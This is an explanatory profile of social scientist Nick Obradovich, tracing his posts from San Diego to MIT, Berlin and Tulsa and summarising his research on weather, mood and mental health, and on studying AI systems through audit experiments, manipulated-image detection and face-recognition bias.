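# Nick Obradovich: from political science to the study of humans and machines

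## Education, posts and collaborators

Nick Obradovich is a social scientist who studies how climate affects human behaviour, how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave, and how the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT may affect mental health. He trained in political science at the University of California San Diego. He has since worked at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a Max Planck institute in Berlin, a climate nonprofit in San Francisco and a psychiatric research institute in Tulsa, Oklahoma. AI researchers know him mainly as the third author of "Machine behaviour", a 2019 article in *Nature* that proposed studying AI systems by observation and experiment, as scientists study animals or people.

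Obradovich probably became an author of "Machine behaviour" mainly because he belonged to the MIT group of Iyad Rahwan, the paper's first author. His training in political science also suited the subject. "Machine behaviour" proposes studying systems whose inner workings are unknown or too complex to read by observing how they respond to different conditions. Social scientists have always had to study people this way, and Obradovich had done so with voters during his doctorate.

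AI has remained the smaller part of his work. Rankless, in its profile *Nick Obradovich*, lists 47 papers, with 20 under sociology and political science, 14 under health and toxicology, and six under AI. The site uses an open database of publications and sorts them roughly. For example, it lists his 2024 paper on language models in psychiatry under a Spanish journal of butterflies and moths. But the proportions fit the rest of his record.

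### Santa Clara and San Diego

Obradovich earned his first degree, in economics and environmental studies, from Santa Clara University in California in 2009. According to the university's undated alumni profile, *ESS Alumnus Nick Obradovich, Postdoctoral Fellow at Harvard and Research Scientist*, he graduated summa cum laude and spent time at Oxford as a visiting student in economics and geography. Iris Stewart-Frey, who taught him in the spring of 2007, remembered him asking about carbon dioxide and ocean acidification when few people outside the sciences connected the two. He told the university that her course was "one of the primary reasons" for his interest in the climate.

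He went on to study political science at UC San Diego. The vita in his dissertation, *Essays on the Politics and Political Effects of Climate Change* (2016), dates his master's degree to 2012 and his doctorate to 2016. The alumni profile dates both degrees to 2016, but the vita is the better source because it is his own.

In the dissertation's introduction, Obradovich complained that political science was "lagging behind other social science disciplines" in its attention to climate change, even though he thought the largest obstacles to dealing with the problem were political. The epigraph quotes a South African member of parliament: "Voters are not concerned about climate change." For the first of the three essays, he matched past temperatures with constituency election results from many countries to see whether voters turned against governing parties in hotter years. This study was observational,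 because researchers can't assign temperatures to constituencies and have to rely on natural variation in the weather. For the second, he and Brigitte Zimmerman used experiments on African voters, some of them in Malawi around its 2014 election, and interviews with politicians to study whether supporting climate policy loses a candidate votes. For the third, he and a fellow student, Scott Guenther, ran survey experiments on what moves people to give money for climate action.

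The US National Science Foundation paid for much of this work, including a grant for supercomputer time, which political science dissertations rarely need. James Fowler and Clark Gibson co-chaired the dissertation committee, which also included Jennifer Burney, Scott Desposato and David Victor. Gibson studies the politics of developing countries, largely in Africa. Fowler, a political scientist known for research on how habits and moods spread through social networks, became one of Obradovich's most regular co-authors. They published joint papers from 2016 to 2021, the last of them on stay-at-home orders during the Covid-19 pandemic.

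In March 2016, while still a doctoral candidate, Obradovich published an article in *Science Advances* with Fowler, Manuel Cebrian and four others on using social media activity to estimate disaster damage. Cebrian is a computer scientist who studies how large groups of people coordinate through networks. He and Obradovich were therefore co-authors before Obradovich took up any post at MIT, and three years later "Machine behaviour" listed Cebrian second and Obradovich third. Esteban Moro, a specialist in data on human movement and social networks, also co-wrote the 2016 article and was still publishing with Obradovich in 2025.

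### Harvard and MIT

Sources differ on what Obradovich did immediately after his doctorate. In May 2016, UC San Diego's press office announced that he would begin a joint postdoctoral appointment at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Kennedy School of Government (Kiderra 2016, *How to Talk About Climate Change So People Will Act*). Santa Clara University describes him as a postdoctoral fellow in the Kennedy School's programme on science, technology and public policy and, at the same time, a research scientist at MIT. According to the MIT Media Lab's page *Nick Obradovich*, he did postdoctoral training at Harvard and then spent several years as a research scientist in the Media Lab's Scalable Cooperation group.

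All three accounts mention a postdoctoral post at Harvard and a position at MIT, but they differ on whether the two overlapped and whether the MIT position was at first a postdoctoral one. The first two accounts deserve more weight on the overlap because Kiderra was writing just before the appointment began and Santa Clara apparently during it, since the newest paper on its list dates from 2017. The Media Lab wrote its summary after he had left, and could easily have simplified two overlapping jobs into consecutive ones. A joint fellowship that became a full post at MIT when the Harvard part ended would fit nearly all the evidence, though no source describes it that way. By April 2018, WeatherNation was introducing him simply as "from MIT" in *Under the Weather* (2018), and PreventionWeb did the same in its report on a 2019 study of how people get used to unusual weather.

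His co-authors include people from both universities. He wrote a paper with Iyad Rahwan and Dustin Tingley, a political scientist at Harvard, on how weather affects the everyday work of government. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2018.

Rahwan, a computer scientist, led Scalable Cooperation, a group at the Media Lab that studied how people cooperate with each other and with machines on a large scale. The public knew the group best for the Moral Machine, a website where millions of visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Obradovich and Rahwan published together in 2018 and 2019. Their joint work included climate research, in the paper with Tingley and a study of weather and mental health, and AI research, in "Machine behaviour". Obradovich thus continued his climate research after joining the group while also working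 on AI, sometimes with the same people.

### Berlin

The best evidence for Obradovich's later moves is the address he gave on his papers. These addresses reliably show where he worked and that he had taken up a post by a certain date. They seldom show when he arrived or left, because months can pass between writing an article and publishing it.

*A 43-Million-Person Investigation into Weather and Expressed Sentiment in a Changing Climate* (Wang, Obradovich and Zheng, 19 June 2020) lists Obradovich at the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. Rahwan founded the centre in 2019 at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, one of a large network of publicly funded German research institutes. The MIT Media Lab describes the centre as a group of social, natural and computer scientists who investigate the human challenges of AI, and lists Obradovich as a senior research scientist and principal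 investigator there.

Obradovich still listed his Berlin address in April 2022 on a short article in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Obradovich and Minor's *Identifying and Preparing for the Mental Health Burden of Climate Change* (2022). He also listed affiliations with MIT's Environmental Solutions Initiative and a centre for marine conservation at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, the ocean and earth science institute of UC San Diego. Kiderra had already called him a fellow there in May 2016, which makes the Scripps fellowship one of the longest-lasting ties of his career, though little else about it is on record.

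Obradovich published with Siqi Zheng from 2020 to 2025, usually together with Jianghao Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zheng is a professor of urban studies and real estate at MIT, where she founded the Sustainable Urbanization Lab in 2019. Obradovich also worked with Kelton Minor from 2022 to 2025 on sleep, mood and online behaviour in bad weather. Minor is a data scientist who was then at the University of Copenhagen and later at Columbia.

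Obradovich also saw AI as a tool for his climate research. X (formerly Twitter) published an account of a project in which he and the environmental economist Frances Moore used tweets to detect when people notice coastal flooding. They sorted the tweets with simple software that looked only at which words occurred. Obradovich told the company that this had "worked fine", but that he wanted to move to deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, because such models were "the future" of finding out what people talk about and how.

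The Media Lab's page is out of date. It still lists him in Berlin and omits the two posts that followed.

### San Francisco and Tulsa

By December 2022 he had left the Max Planck Institute, or at least had a new main job. That month The Verge (2022), in a report on his research with Minor into heatwaves and the mood of tweets, called him chief scientist at Project Regeneration, a nonprofit founded by the environmental writer Paul Hawken to promote practical responses to climate change. Two papers confirm the affiliation. The supplement to Johnson and Obradovich's *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, an experiment on a language model, gives a San Francisco address for the organisation. Minor, Moro and Obradovich's *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity*, a preprint of February 2023, also lists Zheng's Sustainable Urbanization Lab as his second affiliation.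 Because Project Regeneration worked on climate change, the language model experiment suggests that his AI research by then followed his own interests more than his employer's.

His stay was short, and by November 2023 he was Chief Scientist for Environmental Mental Health at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa. On 15 November the institute announced, in *Dr. Nick Obradovich Contributes to Annual Health and Climate Change Report* (2023), that he had contributed to that year's Lancet Countdown, an annual international report on climate and health. He worked on an indicator that tracks how the sentiment of social media posts falls in adverse weather. The institute's staff profile, *Nick Obradovich, Ph.D*, also lists him as an associate investigator and as a research affiliate of the Sustainable Urbanization Lab.

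The Laureate Institute for Brain Research opened in May 2009. Its scientists look for the processes that drive mental illness and try to develop treatments from neuroscience. The psychiatrist Martin Paulus is its president and scientific director. He and Obradovich published the mental health study mentioned above, with Rahwan and Robyn Migliorini, in 2018, five years before the first dated evidence of Obradovich in Tulsa. The study covered two million US residents, according to *The impacts of climate change on occupational health and work*, a later review. Paulus and Obradovich wrote together again in 2024, on language models in psychiatry.

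The 2018 paper may have led to Obradovich's post in Tulsa, and the 2016 paper with Cebrian and Fowler to the one at MIT. Zheng may be a third case, since she and Obradovich were co-authors more than two years before her lab appeared among his affiliations. Academics often hire people they have already worked with, but neither Obradovich nor any of the institutions has said that this happened here. There was also interest in the subject in Tulsa apart from him. UK Biobank, the British health database, lists a project led by Paulus on environmental risks and psychiatric symptoms that started on 30 November 2022, a couple of weeks before The Verge placed Obradovich at Project Regeneration.

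Two years after the preprint on weather and social media, the published version, Minor, Moro and Obradovich (2025), *Worse Weather Amplifies Social Media Activity*, no longer lists the nonprofit among his affiliations. His three affiliations are now the Laureate Institute, the University of Tulsa's Oxley College of Health Sciences, and MIT's Center for Real Estate, where Zheng is faculty director. The Oxley College affiliation may come from his job at the institute, because the University of Tulsa advertises a research partnership between the college and the institute in *About Oxley*.

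The latest dated evidence of where he works is *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods* (Dizikes, 2025), an MIT news article from 21 August 2025 about a study he did with Wang and Zheng. It lists his affiliations as the Sustainable Urbanization Lab and the Laureate Institute. His post at the Laureate Institute, in Tulsa, may have ended since. In November 2026 the institute's website listed its principal, associate and affiliate investigators in a menu on pages such as *Funding Sources*, and Obradovich, formerly an associate investigator, was not on it. This is weak evidence, since he could have kept some other role there, and neither he nor the institute appears to have announced a departure or a new post.

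## Climate and human behaviour

In his climate research, Obradovich mostly studies how heat, rain and storms change what people do and how they feel. To a lesser extent, he studies what persuades people to act on climate change. He uses randomised experiments to study persuasion, because a researcher can decide what people read or write about the climate. To study the effects of weather, which he can't control, he relies on observational studies, like the one on elections, that compare the same places in different weather.

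### What persuades people to give

Environmental campaigns often tell people that they personally cause climate change. In experiments published in 2016, Obradovich and Scott Guenther tested whether this message works. They recruited 1,215 people through the email list of the National Audubon Society, an American wildlife conservation group, and 304 paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

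Software randomly assigned each person a topic for a short paragraph. One group wrote about how they themselves produce emissions, for example by driving or flying. Another wrote about where emissions come from in general, after reading that people produce them "collectively". The control group described their daily routine. Because the topics were assigned at random, the groups should otherwise have been alike on average, so any large difference in their later behaviour probably came from the writing.

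Everyone then had a 1 in 100 chance of winning $100, and had to say in advance how much of it they would give to Audubon's climate work. The regression results that Obradovich reported in his dissertation give these average pledges:

| Subject of the paragraph | Audubon group | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Collective causes | $78.10 | $21.27 |
| Own emissions | $73.87 | $14.28 |
| Daily routine | $72.55 | $14.68 |

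Writing about one's own emissions made almost no difference. Writing about collective causes raised pledges by about 7 percent in the Audubon group. Among the online workers, the collective group pledged about 45 percent more than the control group, a gap that would turn up by chance about one time in twenty if the writing had no effect. It pledged up to 50 percent more than the personal group, a figure that the university's press release, by Kiderra, wrongly gives as the comparison with the control group. The evidence is stronger when Obradovich and Guenther pool the two samples, because the collective group then clearly gave more than both of the others.

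They surveyed the online workers again a few days later, and 238 responded. The collective group still pledged $6.80 more than the personal group, but its lead over the control group had shrunk to $4.82, too small to rule out chance in a sample of that size. Another 451 online workers rated how likely they were to cut their own emissions, and their ratings followed a similar pattern. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against personal appeals than for collective ones.

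It's also not certain that a sense of shared responsibility caused the effect. Only 37 percent of the collective paragraphs in the Audubon sample contained "we" or "our", compared with 13 percent in the control group. Many participants may have written about cars and power stations without feeling blamed. Obradovich and Guenther considered several psychological explanations but said they couldn't settle on one.

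Obradovich told Kiderra that the effects were small for each person, though they could add up to millions of dollars across all climate donations. The pledges were also cheap, because participants had a 1 in 100 chance of winning, so promising an extra $7 cost them seven cents on average. In the Audubon sample, 94 percent already accepted that the climate was changing, as did about 85 percent of the online workers. Obradovich said that researchers still had to find out whether the approach could move people "who are not already sold".

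He and Brigitte Zimmerman also used randomisation to study African voters. In one experiment, they showed people pairs of invented election candidates, each with three promises drawn at random from a list that included reducing poverty and improving healthcare. Candidates got fewer votes when their third promise was to address climate change. Researchers can test an algorithm in much the same way, by changing one line of a job application.

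### Comparing places with themselves

To find out whether heat lowers people's mood, a researcher can compare each place with itself at different temperatures. Comparing hot places with cool ones won't answer the question, because those places also differ in income, age, housing and much else.

In an invented example, Northport is a cool, rich town and Southfield is a hot, poor one. Over 100 days, a researcher records the share of residents in each town who report a low mood.

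| Invented data | Mild days | Hot days | Effect of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northport | 10% (90 days) | 12% (10 days) | 2 points |
| Southfield | 20% (10 days) | 22% (90 days) | 2 points |
| Both towns together | 11% | 21% | 10 points |

Heat adds 2 percentage points in each town. If the researcher lumps all the days together, heat seems to add 10. The extra 8 points appear because most of the hot days in the data fell in Southfield, where people were in a worse mood whatever the weather.

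The researcher subtracts each town's average from its daily figures. This removes the effect of Southfield's poverty, which was the same on hot and mild days. Researchers usually make a similar adjustment for dates, since summer brings school holidays as well as heat, and a recession can hit every town in the same month. Economists call this a fixed-effects model. The remaining variation is in whether a day was hotter than usual for that town at that time of year. Residents don't choose that, so it is fairly close to random assignment.

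The method has two weaknesses that affect all the findings below. First, it removes only the differences that stay constant. If hot days also bring dirtier air, for instance, the researcher has to measure the pollution separately or will attribute its effects to heat. Second, it measures people's responses to an unusual day or month, before they have had time to buy an air conditioner, change their working hours or move.

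### From mood to mental health

Obradovich came to mental health through research on mood. In *Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (2017), Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues matched more than 3.5 billion Facebook and Twitter posts with the local weather. They used sentiment analysis software to score how positive or negative the posts were. Posts were more negative in hot, cold, rainy, humid or cloudy weather. The pattern held after the researchers removed posts about the weather, so complaints about the weather can't fully explain it.

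Obradovich then wondered whether bad days might add up to worse mental health, as he explained in the MIT Media Lab's *We should be worried about the impacts of climate change*. Obradovich, Migliorini and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence of mental health risks posed by climate change*, using a large survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Between 2002 and 2012, nearly 2 million randomly chosen residents told interviewers on how many of the past 30 days their mental health had been "not good", counting stress, depression and problems with emotions. The researchers separated people who reported at least one such day from those who reported none, and made three comparisons.

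They first examined the weather in the month before the interview. When daily highs averaged more than 30°C, the share of people reporting a mental health problem was 0.5 percentage points higher than when they averaged 25 to 30°C. It was 1 point higher than in months of 10 to 15°C, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), in *Study gives depressing look at how climate change puts Americans' mental health*. Rain had a larger effect, with the share 2 points higher in months with more than 25 wet days than in dry months. The effect of heat was 60 percent greater for the poorest quarter of people than for the richest, and twice as great for low-income women as for high-income men.

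These changes are small for any one person, but Obradovich told CNN that if the whole country moved from the 25 to 30°C band to the one above it, about 2 million more people would report difficulties (Scutti, 2018, *As global temperatures rise, so will mental health issues, study says*).

To study slower warming, the researchers compared each of 156 cities in 2002 to 2006 with the same city in 2007 to 2011. For each degree Celsius that a city had warmed, the share of people reporting problems rose by 2 percentage points. The effect was slightly larger in the 78 cities with data for every year.

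Finally, the researchers compared places inside and outside the disaster area of Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. After the storm, reports of poor mental health rose in the disaster area and fell elsewhere, and the researchers estimated the effect of exposure at 4 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that without Katrina, mental health on the Gulf Coast would have improved as it did elsewhere.

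The comparison of cities over several years is the most relevant to climate change, but its result is the least certain. If people adapted quickly, a degree of lasting warming should do less harm than a hot month, yet the estimated harm is larger. However, the later period includes the financial crisis and recession, which hit some American cities much harder than others. If those cities also warmed faster, the estimate would include some of the distress caused by the recession. *The impact of climate change on mental health* (Heinz, 2024) also cites pooled evidence of a smaller effect, an increase of about 0.9 percent per degree. Even if this figure is read as percentage points, it is less than half the estimate of 2 points.

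People in hot places don't generally have worse mental health than people in cold ones, which is puzzling if heat harms mental health. When Scutti asked about this, Obradovich called it one of the "outstanding questions" in the field. People may adapt over a lifetime, or other advantages of warm places may hide the harm. He said the study could show only that warming over time is associated with worsening mental health, on average.

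Jonathan Patz, a health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who wasn't involved in the study, thought it was consistent with other work but pointed out that it relied on a single question about a whole month. One bad day in 30 is also far from enough for a psychiatric diagnosis. Obradovich replied that many people with symptoms never seek treatment or don't meet the criteria for a diagnosis, so medical records would miss them. He added that answers to the question correlate with clinical questionnaires, and that a study of medical records would be a useful next step.

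This is a good defence of the survey as a measure of distress, but it doesn't show that heat causes more depressive illness. There is some other evidence for that. *The impacts of climate change on occupational health and work* summarises a study of Taiwanese health insurance records that found 7 percent more new diagnoses of major depression per degree in regions averaging above 23°C.

Findings on cool weather also show that a fall in the mood of posts doesn't reliably indicate a rise in mental health problems. Baylis and colleagues found that posts became gloomier in the cold. But another team, using the same survey question as Obradovich, found that people were less likely to report bad mental health when days were cooler than a comfortable 60 to 70°F, or about 16 to 21°C (described in The Conversation's *Hotter weather brings more stress, depression and other mental health problems*).

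### Government on hot days

Obradovich's political training is easiest to see in his work on public officials. In his dissertation, he found that governing parties lost votes after hotter years. He then reasoned that if heat affects how ordinary people sleep, feel and move about, it should also affect police officers and inspectors, perhaps just when the public needs them most.

In *Effects of environmental stressors on daily governance*, Obradovich, Tingley and Rahwan (2018) tested this with US records of more than 70 million police stops, 500,000 fatal road crashes and 4 million food safety inspections. In a news report carried by Egypt Independent, Obradovich illustrated the comparison by asking whether a given restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, is more or less likely to be inspected on a summer day that reaches 92°F instead of the usual 90°F.

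Food safety inspections became rarer once the day's high passed about 26°C, and police stops once it passed about 29°C. On days between 30 and 40°C, police made about 1.5 percent fewer stops, while the risk of a fatal crash rose by half a percentage point. Inspectors who went out in the heat found more violations, probably because bacteria such as salmonella multiply faster in warm weather. One news report says that heat prevents about 8,000 inspections a day, but this must be a mistake, since 4 million inspections over five years is only about 2,200 a day.

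Rather than slacking, officers might make fewer stops because there are fewer drivers on the road, although the rise in fatal crashes makes this explanation less likely. Inspectors might skip the safest restaurants on hot days, which would raise the average number of violations per visit even if the food were no worse.

Later research supports the finding on police. Behrer and Bolotnyy (2024), in *Heat and law enforcement*, found that Texas police made fewer arrests per reported crime on the hottest days, a drop that less crime can't easily explain. Courts were also more likely to dismiss arrests made on those days, but judges gave longer sentences in the heat.

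Obradovich, Tingley and Rahwan projected more oversight in the cooler seasons and less in the hotter ones for 2050 and 2099. Kalaugher (2018) reported in *Hotter temperatures reduce food and traffic regulation* that the annual average of police stops would fall in the south of the United States and rise in the north. Williams (2018) objected that alarming projections like these neglect human inventiveness in *Ingenuity's likely to solve future's problems*, an opinion article in an Atlanta newspaper.

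Obradovich had already conceded much of this. He called the temperature projections "very rough". He suggested cheap remedies, such as lighter-coloured police uniforms and, on hot days, inspecting only the restaurants with the worst records. He was reluctant to apply the results outside the United States, though he thought the effects might be larger in poorer countries with weaker institutions.

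### A billion posts

The question of poorer countries is central to a later study covering most of the world. In *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment*, Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries, all made in 2019 on Twitter or Weibo, a similar Chinese service. Dizikes explains that the researchers used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to score posts in 65 languages from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and averaged the scores for each of 2,988 locations. They then compared the scores with the local weather.

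Moderate warmth improved the mood of posts in cooler regions. But when the day's high passed 35°C, sentiment fell by about 25 percent in low- and middle-income countries and about 8 percent in high-income ones. The researchers divided the two groups at a national income of $13,845 per person. The percentages are changes in the scores that software gave to the text, so they don't mean that people were 25 percent less happy.

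In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues examined 440 million Weibo posts from 2014 and found that a day above 35°C lowered sentiment by an amount equal to 89 percent of the usual drop from Sunday to Monday.

Social media users aren't a fair sample of the population. Small children and old people post little or nothing, and in poor countries users are probably richer and more urban than their neighbours. According to the 2025 study, the true effect may be even larger than its estimate, because the very young and the very old are especially vulnerable to heat. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure these groups' moods, and old people may suffer more physically in the heat without a larger drop in mood.

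The people who post may also change with the weather. If gloomy users post more on hot days, average sentiment will fall even though nobody feels any worse. Minor, Moro and Obradovich later found that bad weather does increase social media activity. The best test of this explanation is in the Chinese study, where Wang and colleagues took 554,363 people who had posted on more than 60 days of the year and compared each person's sentiment on different days. The effect of heat was about the same size, so a change in who was posting can't explain much of it, at least among regular users in China.

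The projection for the end of the century is much less certain. Wang, Obradovich and their co-authors estimate that warming will make average sentiment worldwide 2.3 percent lower in 2100 than in 2019. This is far smaller than the 25 percent because it averages over the whole year and all places, including days that never get near 35°C and cool places where some warming improves people's mood. The effect also varies by country. Scimex's *The warming world's going to make most of us unhappier* reports little change for New Zealand but a decline in parts of Australia.

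People may respond to decades of warming differently than to one hot day, and a single year of posts can't show how they adapt over that time. The authors try to account for this by allowing for adaptation as countries grow richer. But this presumably assumes that a poor country will come to respond to heat as rich countries do now. Rich and poor countries differ in far more than money, which is the problem that comparing each place with itself was supposed to solve.

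The Chinese study gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Residents of richer cities coped better with cold than residents of poorer ones, but no better with heat. Subsidised central heating in northern China seemed to protect people's mood in winter, but cities with more air conditioners per household had no clear advantage in summer. People may get used to heat, since a day above 35°C lowered sentiment more in spring than in summer, when such days are common. If habit matters more than income, the 2.3 percent could be too high for places that warm gradually and too low for poor countries relying on economic growth for protection.

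## Studying AI systems as one studies people and animals

*Machine behaviour* (2019) has 23 authors, and Obradovich shared equal credit with the first two, Rahwan and Cebrian. The others included researchers in economics, political science, psychology and animal behaviour, as well as employees of Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

### Why computer science wasn't enough

Most people who study AI systems also build them, so they tend to ask whether a system does its job. A social media site that ranks posts to keep people engaged may succeed and still make politics more polarised, and a test of engagement won't detect that. Rahwan and colleagues also pointed out that computer scientists rarely learn how to design experiments or draw causal conclusions from observational data, while behavioural scientists often can't judge whether an AI technique suits a problem.

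Companies usually keep the code and training data for their AI systems secret. Even a researcher who has both often can't predict what a system will do, because a short training program can produce a very complicated model. The system's surroundings also change, sometimes in response to the system.

To organise the new field, the 23 authors borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. A driverless car that changes lanes can illustrate them:

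- **Mechanism:** what in the car's sensors and software triggers the manoeuvre?
- **Development:** did the car acquire it from its engineers, its training data or its own experience?
- **Function:** what does the behaviour do for the people who make or buy the car, and does that help it spread?
- **Evolution:** which earlier designs does it come from?

The analogy fits the last question least well. Engineers change software on purpose, can copy ideas from anywhere, and can change millions of cars with one update. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledged these differences. The function and evolution of machines are arguably questions more for economists and historians of technology than for biologists.

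Researchers can ask all four questions at three scales. At the smallest scale, they study one machine under different conditions or several machines under the same conditions. The next scale is groups of machines, such as trading programs that react to one another faster than any person can and sometimes cause a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices. The third is people and machines together, which is the hardest to study because each influences the other. For example, customers' choices train a shop's recommendation software, which then affects what they choose.

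Some of the obstacles are legal. A researcher who wants to test a website from outside may have to invent user profiles, which often breaks the site's terms of service. In 2019 it was unclear whether this could lead to civil or criminal penalties under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. A company might also sue researchers whose findings hurt its reputation. Experiments on a live website also need ethical oversight, because they can harm its users.

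The word "behaviour" worried some people because it seemed to imply that machines have a will of their own. In Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan replied that scientists also study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms. The *Nature* article compares AI systems to dogs. If a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible, but it is still useful to know when dogs bite.

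### Changing the name on a CV

In Information Age's *It's time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper*, Obradovich said he wanted to apply tools for studying "black box agents, such as humans and fish" to complex statistical models. His clearest example was software that sorts job applications. A researcher would randomly assign black-, white- and Hispanic-sounding names to CVs and see whether the name alone changed the software's decisions.

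This is an audit experiment, and it relies on random assignment, as his donation experiment did. Suppose a researcher gives the software 3,000 CVs and it shortlists these numbers:

| Invented data | CVs | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Hispanic-sounding name | 1,000 | 270 | 27% |
| Black-sounding name | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |

If names made no difference, a gap as large as the 6 points between white- and black-sounding names would appear by chance in only about one in 400 experiments, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the name affects the decision. A gap as large as the 3 points for Hispanic-sounding names would appear in about one in seven, so the researcher needs more CVs before drawing a conclusion about those names.

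Software also allows a stricter test. An employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names, but when a program scores each CV separately, the first score doesn't affect the second. The researcher can therefore enter 1,000 CVs twice, once under each name. Suppose the software shortlists 230 of them under both names, 70 only under the white-sounding name and 10 only under the black-sounding one. The overall gap is still 6 points, but the researcher knows which 80 decisions depended on the name and can check whether they were all borderline cases.

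Neither version explains why the name matters. The software may have learned from managers who preferred white applicants. Its training data may have included too few black-sounding names for it to handle them well. Or it may respond to the social class a name suggests rather than the ethnicity. The researcher could test the last explanation with names that differ in class but not ethnicity, but would probably need the training data to test the first two.

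Finding no difference would also not rule out ethnic bias, because the software could ignore names and still reject people for their postcode or school, which are often linked to ethnicity.

Others had already run such experiments when Obradovich gave the interview. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018), which he co-authored, describes a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She searched for people's names on Google and found that names associated with black people were more likely to bring up advertisements mentioning arrests.

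### A marketplace for testing algorithms

Epstein and colleagues argued that people were building AI systems faster than anyone could study them. As evidence, they searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from NIPS, a leading AI conference, between 1987 and 2017. They counted a paper as introducing a new model if its abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce". They counted it as a study of existing models if it contained none of those terms but did contain a phrase such as "we examine" or "we compare". The number of papers introducing new models grew much faster than the number studying existing ones.

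This is weak evidence. The word "new" was enough to put a paper in the first group, even if most of it compared old models. The choice of conference is a bigger problem. Epstein and colleagues observed that AI conferences often reject papers without a technical advance, so researchers who study existing systems publish elsewhere. The paper presents three studies, including Sweeney's, as good examples of research on AI behaviour, and none of them appeared at NIPS.

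This research faced practical barriers, though. Only 6 percent of 400 authors at two top AI conferences had shared the code for their new algorithms, and many social scientists couldn't have run the code anyway. The group, again including Obradovich, proposed a solution in *TuringBox* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018), which describes an online marketplace of the same name. Programmers would upload algorithms, or scripts that send requests to a company's system. Researchers would choose the algorithms and the data to feed them, and the platform would return the output. Both sides would earn reputation points.

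In one demonstration, users could replace a word such as "white" with "black" throughout a large collection of texts and see whether sentiment analysis software changed its scores. A constant bias of this kind would matter less in Obradovich's climate research, because it would mostly cancel out when he compared the same place at different times.

The name TuringBox refers to the boxes in which scientists of the 1930s studied animals under controlled conditions. According to an undated list of questions and answers on its website, TuringBox was "not yet a functional site", and it is unclear whether the platform ever fully opened. A company confident that its software was fair might also have uploaded it to prove the point, but a company with something to hide had no reason to take part. Outsiders could still have tested systems that accept public requests, but not those that a bank or police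 force runs privately.

### Spotting altered photographs

The group had more success attracting the public to Deep Angel, a website whose AI system removes objects from photographs. For example, it can remove a boat and fill the gap with plausible sea. In *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) used the site to test whether people learn to recognise such changes. Obradovich was the third author.

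Visitors saw two photographs and guessed which one had something missing. The site then showed them the answer and offered another pair. Between August 2018 and May 2019 it collected 242,216 guesses from about 16,500 internet addresses. The researchers treated each address as one person. Because the site chose photographs at random, later pairs weren't systematically easier than earlier ones.

Among people who made at least ten guesses, accuracy rose from 78 percent on the first pair to 88 percent on the tenth, and then levelled off. People took an average of 74 seconds to get through ten pairs. Their accuracy on the better forgeries also rose, from 75 to 83 percent, so they were learning to spot more than the clumsy ones.

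What they learned is less certain. The altered pictures came from a pool of 440 that visitors had submitted, and the unaltered ones from a standard research collection of 5,008. Some people may have learned to tell the two sources apart, which wouldn't help them with fakes elsewhere. Groh and colleagues said their results applied only to images from their system. They also couldn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of seeing the right answer.

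They nevertheless argued that if exposure to fakes works like a vaccine, withholding AI systems that can produce them could leave the public unprepared. OpenAI had recently withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly to prevent misuse.

Later evidence makes this look optimistic. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), participants mostly guessed at random, and on average rated AI-generated media as more likely to be human-made than machine-made. Spotting a missing boat is a different task from recognising a wholly artificial picture. But people can learn to recognise fakes only if the fakes contain visible mistakes, and newer systems make fewer mistakes.

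### Errors in face recognition

In Berlin, Obradovich joined a study that found face recognition software works much better for some groups than for others. Serna, Morales and colleagues (2019) tested two widely used models, VGG-Face and ResNet-50, in *Algorithmic Discrimination*. Each model turns a photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. Obradovich was the fifth of six authors, and the first three worked on face recognition in Madrid, so his part in the technical work was probably small.

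Standard collections of test photographs contain too few people from some groups to compare them properly. The researchers therefore used a new collection of 24,000 people, with 4,000 in each of six groups. They divided people by gender and three broad categories of ancestry, and acknowledged that three categories can't represent the world's ethnic groups. These were the error rates:

| Ancestry and gender | VGG-Face | ResNet-50 |
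|---|---|---|
| European men | 7.99% | 1.60% |
| European women | 9.38% | 1.96% |
| African or South Asian men | 12.03% | 2.15% |
| African or South Asian women | 13.95% | 3.61% |
| East Asian men | 18.43% | 3.25% |
| East Asian women | 23.66% | 5.07% |

These figures appear in the paper's table as rates of false matches, where the software mistakes two different people for the same person, and in its text as equal error rates, which are a different measure. The gaps between groups are the same whichever label is correct.

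Both models made about three times as many errors with East Asian women as with European men. ResNet-50 was much more accurate overall, and its error rate for East Asian women was lower than VGG-Face's for European men, but its relative gap between the two groups was slightly larger. Improving a model's average accuracy can therefore reduce errors for every group and still leave some with far more errors than others.

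Unlike the researcher with the CVs, Serna and colleagues could look for causes inside the models. They found that the models recognised that two photographs showed the same person about equally well in the best and worst groups, but had more trouble telling East Asian women apart. Only 9 percent of the people in popular face databases were of East Asian ancestry, which suggests that the models had too few examples to learn which features distinguish one East Asian face from another.

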